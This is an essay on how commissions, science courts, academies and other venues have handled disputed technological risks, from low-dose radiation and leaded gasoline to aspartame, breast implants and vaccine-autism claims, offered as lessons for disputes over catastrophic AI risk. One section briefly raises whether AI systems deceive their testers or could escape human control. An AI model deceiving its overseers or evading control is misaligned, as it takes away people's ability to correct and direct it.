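# Institutional venues for settling contested claims about technological risk

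## What would it take to settle a dispute about a technological risk?

Governments regularly have to decide what to do about a technology while qualified people disagree about how dangerous it is. Officials can rarely judge such a dispute themselves, so they refer it to a commission, an academy of sciences, a tribunal or a group of ordinary citizens, or sometimes back to the disagreeing experts with instructions to work together. "Venue" here means any institution or procedure to which people bring a disputed claim for an answer. The long record of venues with older technologies is now relevant to advanced artificial intelligence, because experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

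An American dispute over low doses of radiation shows what a venue has to deal with. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin were scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California, which did research for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The permissible dose to the population was 0.17 rads (a unit of radiation dose) a year. That October they told a symposium in San Francisco that, by their calculation, 17,000 more people would get cancer every year if everyone in the United States received this dose throughout life (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). They later raised the number to 32,000. One of the AEC's commissioners estimated that all the nuclear plants then running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case a year.

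The two sides assumed different doses, so both could have done their sums correctly. Calabrese reconstructs the larger number in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*. The firm data on humans came from doses of about 100 rads, and Gofman and Tamplin drew a straight line from there down to zero, so that each rem added 1% to the cancer rate. A dose of 0.17 rem a year for thirty years comes to about 5 rem, which would mean 5% more cancer. On a natural rate of 280 cases per 100,000 people a year, that is 14 more per 100,000, or 14,000 among Americans over thirty. An allowance for children brought the total to about 16,000, slightly below the number in Walker's account, and a later decision to treat radiation as twice as potent doubled it. The commissioner started from what the plants would actually emit. A scientist at another AEC laboratory complained that Gofman and Tamplin had given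 a "fictitious dose" to a "fictitious population".

This dispute was partly factual, over whether a small dose spread over years does as much harm per rad as a large dose received at once. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that it does, while the AEC's staff pointed to strong but inconclusive evidence that it does less. The two sides also disagreed about future exposure. Gofman and Tamplin conceded that atomic energy had so far exposed the population to far less than 0.17 rads, but they expected the industry to grow and did not trust it to stay far below a limit that remained in force. The AEC saw no way for a whole country to receive a dose that the rules allowed only at a plant's boundary. Finally, they disagreed about how much risk is acceptable. Gofman and Tamplin held that regulators should make the most cautious assumption where knowledge is missing. Their critics wanted to weigh the risk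 against the benefits of nuclear power and the air pollution from burning fossil fuels.

Settling one of these points does little to settle the others. If an experiment had shown that low doses were as harmful as Gofman and Tamplin supposed, the AEC could still have replied that nobody was going to receive them. The two sides could also have agreed on the expected number of deaths and still disagreed about whether the electricity was worth those deaths.

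### Trans-science

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that laboratory work cannot always settle even the factual part of a dispute. He used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His main example was the effect of doses in this same range. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirem, close to the permitted yearly dose, should raise the rate by half of one per cent. Testing that directly at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Even at the much weaker 60% level, it would take 195 million.

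The numbers are so large because mutations also occur without radiation, and their frequency varies by chance from one group of mice to another. The groups must be big enough for this chance variation to shrink below the effect. The required size grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many mice. Weinberg noted that raising the dose to 5 rem, about what a woman might accumulate over her child-bearing years, would cut the number to some 10 million. But that would ignore the difference between a dose received slowly and one received at once, which was the point in dispute, and the result would still be about mice. No finite experiment can prove that something is harmless, because there may be an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

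Weinberg also applied the term to very rare events. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by drawing a tree of possible component failures and combining their known failure rates. The result may be something like one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such numbers because nobody can show that the tree includes every way a reactor can fail. Checking one by observation, he wrote, would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. He also used the term for the behaviour of individual people, who vary too much for precise prediction, and for choices about which research is worth doing, because those depend on values.

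Weinberg's category is broad. A correspondent in the same journal, in a letter also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The objection seems right, and it matters for the choice of venue. If an answer is only years away, a government can pay for the research and adopt a cautious rule in the meantime. Indirect evidence can also shift informed opinion without settling the question. Weinberg cited experiments suggesting that the dose-response curve is not a straight line at low doses.

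He advised matching the procedure to the question, and took the proposed supersonic airliner as an example. Experts agreed that more sunlight causes more skin cancer, so ordinary scientific methods could handle that question. The question of whether engine exhaust would thin the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific, and he thought a formal contest between opposing experts might help there, mainly by forcing them to admit where their knowledge stopped. The decision whether to build the aircraft belonged to politics. He complained that neither side in the radiation quarrel had been quite willing to call the question unresolvable. Courts of scientists later adopted this separation of facts from values as a rule of procedure, with mixed results.

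### How controversies end

Disputes about technological risk often end, or at least go quiet, without anyone answering the question. Engelhardt and Caplan edited the standard collection on the subject, *Scientific Controversies* (1987), with case studies ranging from the supposed cancer drug Laetrile to nuclear power. In one chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp points out that the word "closure" covers both a final resolution and an ending reached without finding the truth. The endings fall into five types.

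A controversy can end by sound argument, when the evidence leaves an informed person no good reason to dissent. It can end by consensus, when the experts come to agree, with or without good grounds. It can end by procedure, as when a licensing board with legal authority rules that a reactor is safe enough, and the ruling stands even if the objectors still disagree. The parties can also negotiate terms they can live with. When the AEC drafted tighter limits in 1971, it proposed a ceiling of 100 man-rem (the combined doses of everyone living within fifty miles of a plant) but published 400 after protests from Congress and the utilities; neither number was a scientific finding about radiation. Finally, a controversy can end because people lose interest.

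These types overlap in practice, and a procedure may be designed to look better than it is. In *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, Markle and Chubin (1987) studied a conference that the US National Institutes of Health held to reach agreement on liver transplants. They concluded that such conferences served to contain controversy rather than resolve it.

The history of leaded gasoline shows that a dispute can end with the wrong answer. Researchers at General Motors found in 1922 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and the fuel went on sale the next year. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, describe what followed. General Motors paid for a safety study by the federal Bureau of Mines, and in 1924 the company that marketed the additive gained the right to approve anything the bureau published. That October, five workers died and 35 suffered severe poisoning at a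 Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey. The day after the fifth death, the bureau released findings that cleared the fuel. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, asked for an investigation by a public body "beyond suspicion".

The critics got roughly what they had asked for. Manufacturers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee. Its investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, some of whom had worked with leaded fuel for about two years. In January 1926 the committee reported that it had found no definite cases of poisoning from the fuel and no good grounds for banning it, provided that suitable regulations governed its sale. It added that it had studied few people for a short time, that wider use might cause harm that developed more slowly, and that the government should keep investigating. Sales resumed and the controversy faded.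 Rosner and Markowitz note that most public health experts came to think the controversy over leaded fuel had begun in the 1970s.

In a speech of April 1925, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". By the 1970s virtually every country used it. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, attributes millions of premature deaths to leaded fuel and holds that no level of lead is safe. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not propose a health-based limit until February 1972. Even then, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists willing to support it publicly.

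### Four tests

A venue can therefore succeed in one respect and fail badly in another, so it helps to ask separately whether its answer proved right, whether the losing side accepted it, whether decision-makers acted on it, and whether it came in time.

An answer proves right if later, better evidence supports it. The lead committee's narrow finding, that some men in Ohio were not visibly ill after two years, may well have been accurate, but governments drew a disastrous conclusion from it. The test is harder to apply to forecasts. If a panel gives a disaster a 10% chance and the disaster does not happen, that outcome neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

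Acceptance means the losers stop contesting the answer, even if they dislike its consequences. Action means officials did something because of the answer. An answer comes in time if it arrives before the decision it was meant to inform, or while changing course is still practical. The lead committee took about seven months and the government followed its advice, so a reviewer in 1930 might have called it a model.

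In the radiation dispute, by contrast, the government acted fairly quickly but did not win over the critics. In early 1970 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to reassess the risk. Without waiting for the reassessment, the AEC proposed design targets in June 1971 that in effect cut the permissible exposure by a factor of a hundred. Gofman and Tamplin had originally asked for a factor of ten, but by then they wanted no permissible exposure at all, and Gofman dismissed the change because the old limits remained in the regulations.

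Who was right depends on which later estimate one uses. In 1972 the academy's committee estimated that the full permitted dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. That is lower than Gofman and Tamplin's numbers, though not drastically, and theirs counted cases rather than deaths. Calabrese, a severe critic of both men, notes that about a decade after their first estimate, the leading advisory bodies put the risk about ten times lower than the two men had.

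The argument continues. The academy's committee endorsed the "linear no-threshold" model, in which harm is proportional to dose and no dose is entirely safe. In a 2025 order, the president criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the AEC as regulator, proposed in 2026 to keep the model but drop the rule that plants must hold exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Fortune (2026) reported that the Energy Department had already stopped using that rule.

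The four tests are related to a better-known set of criteria. David Cash and colleagues argued in 2003 that decision-makers use scientific information when it is credible, salient and legitimate. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. *From regional climate models to usable information* explains that credible information meets accepted scientific standards, salient information is relevant to the people who need it, and legitimate information comes from a fair and unbiased process that takes account of different interests. Legitimacy should make the losers more willing to accept an answer, and salience should make officials more likely to act on it before it is too late. But these criteria describe the information and how people produced it, while the four tests concern what happened afterwards. The difference is greatest for credibility. The 1926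 report met respectable standards for its day, because it compared exposed men with unexposed ones and kept most of its examiners ignorant of which was which, but it was a poor guide to the next fifty years.

### Why track records are hard to compare

Ranking venues by their scores on the four tests would be misleading, mainly because venues do not receive the same disputes. A government may send an academy a question on which the evidence is nearly in, and convene citizens to consider one that experts have already failed to settle. The academy will then look better at settling disputes, whatever the merits of its method. Some disputes reach a venue only because a minister wants to postpone a decision, and if the resulting report is ignored, that is little evidence about the quality of the work.

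Reporting is also skewed, because organisers write up the exercises they are proud of and sponsors publicise the results they like. In a small example from the lead study, General Motors insisted on silence until the Bureau of Mines finished its work, but months before then its research director told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger.

The hardest problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the venue. The AEC's regulatory staff were working on stricter radiation limits before Gofman and Tamplin became famous, and the agency also feared losing authority to the new Environmental Protection Agency. Walker thinks it unlikely that the AEC would have defied its congressional overseers and much of the industry in 1971 without public pressure. His judgment is a good one, but it can't be tested. Research on policy advice faces the same problem.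 *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of pilot projects, measured changes in decision-makers' views instead of their decisions, because so many other things influence decisions that the projects' effect would be hard to demonstrate. Case histories can still show how a design fails and what its participants did when it worked, but they can't be used to rank the venues.

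### The venues and the claim about AI

Five kinds of venue have been tried or seriously proposed for disputes about technology. In a science court, scientists argue opposite sides of a disputed fact before a bench of other scientists. A blue-ribbon commission is a temporary body of eminent people whom a government appoints to investigate and report. A national academy convenes an expert committee to write a consensus study, a report that it expects all the members to agree on. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design and carry out a study together. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

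The disputed claim about AI is that it may cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, any of which would count as a catastrophe in the term "catastrophic AI risk". Control is lost when humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The dispute involves every kind of disagreement that divided the AEC from its critics. Whether an existing system deceives the people who test it is a question of fact, though companies hold much of the evidence. Predictions about whether systems built some years from now will escape control have the same weakness as Weinberg's reactor estimate, because nobody can list every way for things to go wrong. Acceptable risk is a separate question, since two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about what chance of extinction the technology's benefits justify.

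## What did the science court promise, and what happened when courts of scientists were tried?

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who directed an industrial laboratory in Massachusetts, proposed in 1967 that scientists should settle disputed facts by something like a trial. He presented the idea to a congressional committee and then published it in *Science*. He had in mind "mixed decisions", in which a government has to combine science with political or moral choices before scientists agree on the facts. Officials facing such decisions usually turned to a committee of scientific advisers. According to *Science Court* (Jurs 2010), Kantrowitz distrusted these committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and lacked public accountability.

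Arthur Kantrowitz wanted officials to separate the scientific part of a decision from the political and moral part, someone other than the advocates to judge the science, and the judges to publish their findings. His first article drew little attention. In 1975 he made the proposal again in *American Scientist*, adding cross-examination and a group of distinguished people who would devote themselves to judging.

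Meanwhile, Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University who was studying the disputes over nuclear power and fluoridation, had arrived at nearly the same scheme. In *The Science Court* (Mazur 1993), he recalls the example he used to mark the limits of the judges' authority. They might decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers in a population, but they had no special wisdom about how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity. In the radiation dispute of 1969, such a court could have considered how much harm a rad does at low doses, but it would have left the permissible limit to the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress.

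Kantrowitz, who was well connected, persuaded President Gerald Ford's administration to set up a task force on the idea, with himself as chairman and Mazur as a member. He called his invention the "Institution for Scientific Judgment", but a journalist called it the "science court" in February 1976, and that name stuck. Kantrowitz and Mazur came to regret the name because it made people think of Galileo's judges.

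### The 1976 design

The task force published an interim report in *Science* in 1976, drafted mostly by Kantrowitz and Mazur. It proposed that organisers start with a policy dispute and reduce it to questions of fact. They would then invite interested groups to submit proposals for arguing each side, and choose the advocates much as an agency chooses a contractor. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research, would pay for a first trial.

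The judges would be established scientists from fields adjacent to the disputed one. If the question was whether a chemical causes cancer, a statistician or a physiologist might serve as a judge, but not anyone who had done research on that chemical. A scientist advised by a lawyer would act as referee and keep order.

Before any hearing, each side would write down the facts its case rested on, leaving out policy preferences, and the other side would accept or challenge each statement. Mazur considered this step the most important addition to the early proposals because it would produce a list of agreed facts even if nobody argued about the rest. The challenged statements would go to a public hearing, where each advocate could cross-examine the other side on its whole position.

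Finally, the judges would publish a report containing the statements nobody had challenged, their own opinions on the challenged ones, and the points on which too little was known for any finding. They could suggest research to fill the gaps, but they could not recommend a policy. The court's proposers hoped this would provide a defensible technical basis for decisions that could not wait, but they wrote, "We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*).

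### The case for a court

The argument for the court starts with the failings of the alternatives. In the mid-1970s the *New York Times* ran some advertisements in which hundreds of scientists opposed nuclear power and others in which hundreds supported it. Readers could tell that scientists disagreed, but not what they disagreed about. Kantrowitz held that any scientist who addresses the public or officials on facts that bear on policy should be ready to answer questions from expert opponents. Scientists who sign petitions or give advice in closed meetings never have to do that.

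He also meant the court to limit the power of scientists. An expert who is trusted on the facts can slip in a policy preference, and a politician can present a political choice as something the science requires. A separate body that publishes only the facts makes both harder to do. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, an essay that returns to the proposal, adds that open debate can expose hidden assumptions in scientific advice and help opposition parties offer informed alternatives.

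The argument for a science court is hard to dismiss because a government will act on some version of the facts with or without one. A published finding may be wrong as often as a private one, but outsiders are much more likely to discover the mistake if they can read the finding and the objections to it.

For a few months the proposal had many supporters. About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters attended a meeting on it at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic, left the meeting in favour of a trial of the idea. Both candidates in that year's presidential election endorsed the principle, and by January 1977 so had 28 scientific organisations. The plan faded after Jimmy Carter took office. Kantrowitz's explanation was that elected officials did not want an institution that would limit their freedom to state the facts as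 they liked. Mazur's explanation, which is perhaps more likely, was that the new White House had other priorities.

### The Minnesota power line

A state governor offered the best chance to try out a science court. Two electricity cooperatives wanted to bring power from a coal-fired plant in North Dakota on a 400-kilovolt direct-current line, about 170 miles of it in Minnesota. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a 1978 news report that also covers the science court, explains how the route came to cross farmland. Federal agencies would not allow the line beside interstate highways because it would be unsightly, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The utilities then proposed routes that ran diagonally across many farmers' fields, with towers up to 180 feet high.

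Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976, after the state had approved the line. His staff identified three complaints and thought the courts should deal with whether farmers were getting enough compensation, and the legislature with whether the utilities had followed the siting law. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court to consider the third, health and safety. Officials at the Ford Foundation and the NSF were willing to fund it.

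The utilities agreed with Perpich that the court should hear only health and safety questions. The farmers wanted it to also consider the need for the line, alternative routes, the effects on farming, and the use of eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public purposes. They also wanted the governor, rather than scientists, to be the judge. Perpich rejected both demands in the spring of 1978.

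Alice Tripp, one of the protesting farmers, gives a different reason for the failure. In *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp, 1980), she writes that the farmers would have accepted a science court if construction had stopped while it sat, and that the utilities refused. The offer required the farmers to suspend their protests while construction continued, so the line would be up before the court reported. The two accounts are compatible, since either disagreement would have been enough to stop the plan. No science court sat in Minnesota, in 1977 or later. Physics Today reports that the court "never materialized", and *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks, 1980), a review with Minnesota as its case study, confirms that nobody had yet convened one anywhere.

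Barry Casper, a physicist at a Minnesota college, and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed the protesters and published their conclusions in the *Hastings Center Report* in August 1978. They found that the farmers mainly objected to giving up their land without consent for a public need they doubted existed. Health had never been the main grievance, but it had become prominent partly because procedures such as environmental impact statements gave protesters a place to raise it, and partly because an uncertain danger is a good issue to organise around. Casper was not a detached observer by then, as he and Tripp ran against Perpich's ticket in that year's Democratic primary and won 20% of the vote. But the farmers' demands in the negotiations fit his account better than the governor's.

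Kantrowitz replied that a broader forum was fine as long as the science court handled only the factual part. He also thought Perpich lacked the power to make anyone take part. By then the dispute had moved to the fields. MinnPost reports that the governor made 175 state troopers available in January 1978, that protesters shot out at least 9,500 insulators, and that they brought down sixteen towers by 1983. The line went into service in August 1979.

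Banks concluded that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions that divide scientists, but not with controversies that have already reached the public. If so, this is a severe limitation, because governments least need a new institution for quiet disputes among specialists.

### The objections and the small trials

Critics had predicted some of this. Casper argued in 1976 that choosing which questions are significant already involves political judgment, and the Minnesota dispute supports his argument. Everyone there agreed that health was a factual question, but they disagreed about why the court should hear that question rather than the question of whether the power line was needed.

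Mazur argues from experience that factual questions can be separated from policy. At Syracuse he refereed the first stages of a science court on whether the fields around high-voltage alternating-current lines harm health, a contentious issue in New York State. The leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings for three years without communicating directly. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who believed that there was a hazard, wrote a list of factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable, Becker and Marino revised them, and the opponents found the new list much better. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the factual issues could be isolated. Kantrowitz ran hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the leaking chemical dump at Love Canal and on the feasibility of the "Star Wars" missile defence, and Mazur reports no serious trouble in keeping policy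 out of those either.

This shows that opponents can word a question without taking sides on policy. A philosopher's more basic objection concerns how anyone answers the question once it is worded. *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (Cranor 1993) is about how regulators identify chemicals that cause cancer. Suppose ten cancers would be normal in a group of workers and sixteen occur. Chance alone would produce sixteen or more a little under 5% of the time. Given the same data, a judge who applies the usual 5% threshold calls the study positive, while a judge who requires 1% calls it negative.

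The right threshold for accepting that a chemical is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. Researchers guard mainly against false positives, because a false discovery misdirects later work. A health agency may worry more about false negatives, which leave people exposed to a poison. A science court that adopted the researchers' threshold would therefore favour the chemical's manufacturer while appearing neutral. The judges could avoid this by reporting only raw tumour counts, but Cranor thinks few people outside the field could use such a report. He seems too pessimistic, since a court could publish its best estimate with a range of uncertainty and leave the threshold to officials. The 1976 design, however, asked the judges for opinions on whether disputed statements were correct.

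Judges would also be limited by the fact, noted by Weinberg, that no experiment can prove something harmless. Mazur (1981) imagines a science court hearing a claim that apple juice is harmful. Against the claim, the judges could say only that nobody had found harm.

Other critics disliked the courtroom format. The lawyer Abraham Sofaer called adversary procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because its purpose is to secure a fair contest. It can also be very slow. Field recalls a trial-type federal hearing on whether peanut butter should be 87.5% or 90% peanuts, which lasted more than ten years and filled 7,700 pages. In *Science Court*, a letter to the editor of The Scientist, Robert Kates describes a court-like hearing he took part in, which the Federation of American Scientists organised to inform the World Bank's policy on global warming. He had thought the idea worth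 trying but came away "much discouraged", complaining that the hearing was litigious.

A federal energy agency had a better experience with a similar procedure in the spring of 1977, when it compared eleven unconventional designs for fusion reactors. Advocates, who had usually helped to develop a design, defended it; appointed critics looked for its weaknesses; and a panel scored its physics, its engineering and its appeal as a power plant. The official in charge told Physics Today that some critics had not taken the job seriously, but that the participants had behaved "much more like scientists than lawyers". Critics sometimes came round when an advocate produced convincing evidence. The participants all worked in one field, however, and the agency also controlled the research money. Kantrowitz himself pointed out that the agency, unlike Perpich, had been able to impose the procedure. The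 exercise is decent evidence that adversary roles need not harden scientists' positions, but we can learn little from it about opponents who have been fighting in public.

The third common objection concerned the judges. One critic argued that anyone competent to follow the dispute would already have a firm view of it. Kantrowitz proposed recruiting judges from neighbouring fields, which should reduce bias from professional loyalties, but do less about bias from views on industry or government. Others feared that the judges would have too much authority. The biologist Barry Commoner saw the court as an attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science, and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin warned that people would read the findings as more definite than the judges intended.

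Mazur eventually came to think that the judges were unnecessary. In the small trials, experts who had long misunderstood each other found that they disagreed less than they had thought. None of the remaining disagreements could be resolved with the available data, so a panel of judges would only have announced that the answer was unknown. He proposed replacing the panel with a referee who would help the two sides write down where they agreed and disagreed. That would bring the procedure close to its main rival, a study that the opponents design together. Field was less sure that judges were unnecessary, because people who benefit from the status quo tend to bargain only when they might lose, and they might lose if a third party can declare their evidence inadequate.

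Mazur's own experience supports Field on this. In every trial, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, and the winning side had to be prodded. A science court on AI would face the same obstacle, because AI companies can keep building without one.

### Aspartame: scientists as judges

The board that considered the sweetener aspartame is probably the closest thing to Kantrowitz's tribunal that has ruled on a public dispute. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aspartame in 1974. Two people objected: John Olney, a psychiatrist and brain researcher who had shown that related substances destroy brain cells in infant mice, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer. They gave up their right to a formal, trial-type hearing in exchange for a Public Board of Inquiry, a new procedure in which independent scientists would hear the evidence. The FDA suspended its approval in 1975 over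 doubts about the manufacturer's studies, and checking those studies took years.

The board met in early 1980. Its members were Walle Nauta, a neuroanatomist, Vernon Young, a nutrition scientist, and Peter Lampert, a pathologist. The FDA asked them whether aspartame could damage the brain and whether it could cause brain tumours. The agency also asked whether, given their answers, it should allow aspartame on the market, a question Kantrowitz would have excluded.

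In September 1980 the board found that aspartame in normal amounts would not damage the brain, which had been Olney's original concern. It also found that the rat studies did not rule out a risk of tumours, and it recommended withholding approval until better studies were done. The following July a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, overruled the board and approved aspartame for dry foods. He judged that the same rat studies showed aspartame was adequately safe, and he cited as further support a newer Japanese study that the board had not seen.

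The law required the manufacturer to prove with reasonable certainty that an additive was harmless. The board and Hayes disagreed about the rat data, but also about how much doubt the law permitted, a kind of judgment that Cranor says a science court can't avoid. The board's members had no particular expertise on that point, and once they had ruled on it, the commissioner had good reason to treat the whole decision as his to make.

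Later evidence has largely supported Hayes on brain tumours. In 2006 researchers at the National Cancer Institute reported on more than 470,000 older Americans and found no link between aspartame and brain cancer. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", on limited evidence that mostly concerned the liver, while a separate expert committee left the acceptable daily intake unchanged. This does not prove the board wrong, because it had said only that the studies of 1980 were inadequate. But its ruling did not bind the losing side. The manufacturer got its approval within a year, and Olney was still arguing in 1996 that aspartame might explain a rise in brain tumours. The board reported before the decision it was meant to inform, but six years after the objections.

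### Breast implants: a panel inside a court

Meanwhile, a 1993 Supreme Court ruling gave American judges their own reason to want scientific help. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* required federal trial judges to check whether an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the testimony. Jurs notes that under the older rule, judges only had to ask whether scientists generally accepted a method.

In 1996 Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, was supervising the early stages of thousands of lawsuits by women who believed that silicone breast implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, such as lupus. He used an existing power to appoint a panel of four experts: the immunologist Betty Diamond, the epidemiologist Barbara Hulka, the toxicologist Nancy Kerkvliet and the rheumatologist Peter Tugwell. They were to review the research on whether implants cause such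 diseases, and they had no say in who owed damages.

The two sides submitted studies, and their experts gave presentations. The panel reported at the end of 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants cause connective tissue disease or immune system disorders. Lawyers then questioned the panel members under oath, and the recordings could be played to juries. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to throw out the report because Tugwell had financial dealings with one of the manufacturers while serving on the panel. Pointer refused, but the episode shows how hard it is to find neutral experts, even for a court.

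The answer has mostly held up. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, agreed with it in 1999. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, but Pointer had not asked the panel about cancer. Some later large patient studies reported higher rates of a few autoimmune diseases, though the FDA doubted that their data could support that conclusion. Many women with implants have never accepted that their symptoms have another cause. In 2021 the FDA ordered a prominent warning on the packaging that mentions both such symptoms and the lymphoma.

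The report made cases against the manufacturers much harder to win, but it came late. The FDA had restricted the implants in 1992. Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995 and had agreed to a $3.2 billion settlement some months before the panel finished. The panel probably couldn't have finished much sooner, because several of the large studies it relied on had only appeared in the mid-1990s, and without them it might well have had to report that nobody knew the answer.

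### Autism: scientists before lawyers

The US vaccine court is a branch of the Court of Federal Claims in which families seek compensation for vaccine injuries. Its judges, called special masters, are lawyers. By the late 2000s about 5,000 families had filed claims that vaccines had caused their children's autism. The court chose test cases to examine the science for all of them. Three concerned the theory that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism in combination with thimerosal, a mercury-containing preservative that had been used in other vaccines. Three more concerned thimerosal alone.

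The hearings ran from June 2007 into 2008, and one of them provides a strong argument for cross-examining scientists. The family of Michelle Cedillo relied on a Dublin laboratory that had reported measles virus in the intestines of autistic children. The genetic material of the measles virus is RNA, which a laboratory has to convert to DNA before the test can detect it. Stephen Bustin, an expert on the technique, had examined the laboratory's records and testified that it had got positive results even when it left out the conversion. It must therefore have been detecting stray DNA from contamination, which readers of the published paper could not have known.

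The three special masters rejected the MMR theory in February 2009 and the thimerosal theory in March 2010, and did not consider either question close. An appeals court upheld the MMR rulings that reached it. The families lost even though they only had to show that the vaccine had more likely than not caused the child's condition, a lower bar than most scientists would set. Later research supports the rulings. A 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no increase in autism after the MMR vaccine.

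The proceeding worked as a way of deciding claims, and the remaining autism cases collapsed, but it failed to end the controversy. It also came late, since manufacturers had removed thimerosal from nearly all routine childhood vaccines by 2001, before most of the families had filed. Many campaigners saw the court as an arm of the government that had promoted the vaccines, and the government was the opposing party in every case.

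In 2025 one of the best-known of those campaigners, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., became health secretary. In July he promised to overhaul the compensation programme. On its website, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of his department, had told parents that vaccines do not cause autism. That November it revised the page to describe that statement as not "evidence-based", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility for vaccines given to infants. Mazur's apple juice example applies here too, since no set of studies could rule out every possible effect of every vaccine. A few weeks later a World Health Organization committee reviewed the research and reaffirmed that it showed no causal link. The CDC had cited no discovery that undermined the court's rulings of 2009 and 2010, but the question was open again as a matter of government policy.

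### How near these bodies came to the original

All three tribunals had legal backing that Perpich lacked, from an agency's regulations, a federal judge and an act of Congress, and an opponent who stayed away would have risked losing. This supports Kantrowitz's view that the Minnesota attempt failed because it lacked power, but not his hope that both sides of a public dispute would come voluntarily because the procedure was fair.

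The rule against policy advice seems to have worked better in practice than one would expect from the philosophical argument about it. Pointer's panel kept to the facts, and judges and lawyers used its report. The aspartame board also recommended a decision, and the official responsible for that decision overruled it. Two cases can't establish much, especially since the panel had far better studies to work with than the board did, but they suggest that scientists are easier to ignore when they rule on how much doubt the law should tolerate.

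Losing parties seem to care less about the judges' credentials than Kantrowitz supposed. Scientists judged the implant question and lawyers judged the autism question, and their answers held up about equally well. In both disputes, many people continued to believe they had been injured. They had usually seen an illness follow an implant or a vaccination, and a finding about group averages does not explain what happened to a particular person.

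The cheapest part of the 1976 design requires opponents to begin by writing out their factual claims and marking which of the other side's claims they accept. Mazur found this the most useful thing his trials produced, and it needs very little money and no judges or verdict. None of the three proceedings began this way, so it remains untested in a dispute of this size.

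## When do blue-ribbon commissions settle a question?

Governments rarely convene a court of scientists, but they often appoint commissions. In the United States, the president can create one by executive order, a cabinet secretary can charter one, and Congress can set one up by statute. Whoever creates the commission writes its mandate (the questions it must answer), sets its deadline, arranges its funding, and usually chooses its members. An academy of sciences, by contrast, picks its own committees. A commission can't compel testimony or documents without subpoena power, which normally has to come from a legislature. It dissolves after it reports, and the government is free to ignore its advice.

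### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators, who thought the system was filling with water, cut back the emergency cooling. That left much of the core uncovered and wrecked it.

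Two weeks later President Jimmy Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island and gave it six months. Its chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The other members included a nuclear engineer, the governor of Arizona, the head of the steelworkers' union and a woman who lived near the plant. The commission's report, *The Need for Change* (1979), describes how they worked. In May Congress gave them the power to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Their staff grew to more than 60 and took over 150 depositions, and the members held twelve days of public hearings.

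They needed those powers because some of the most important evidence was in company files. In September 1977 a similar valve had stuck at another plant, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at 9% of full power, and no harm resulted. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memo 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident warning that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out the danger in January 1978, but the NRC did not alert the utilities either.

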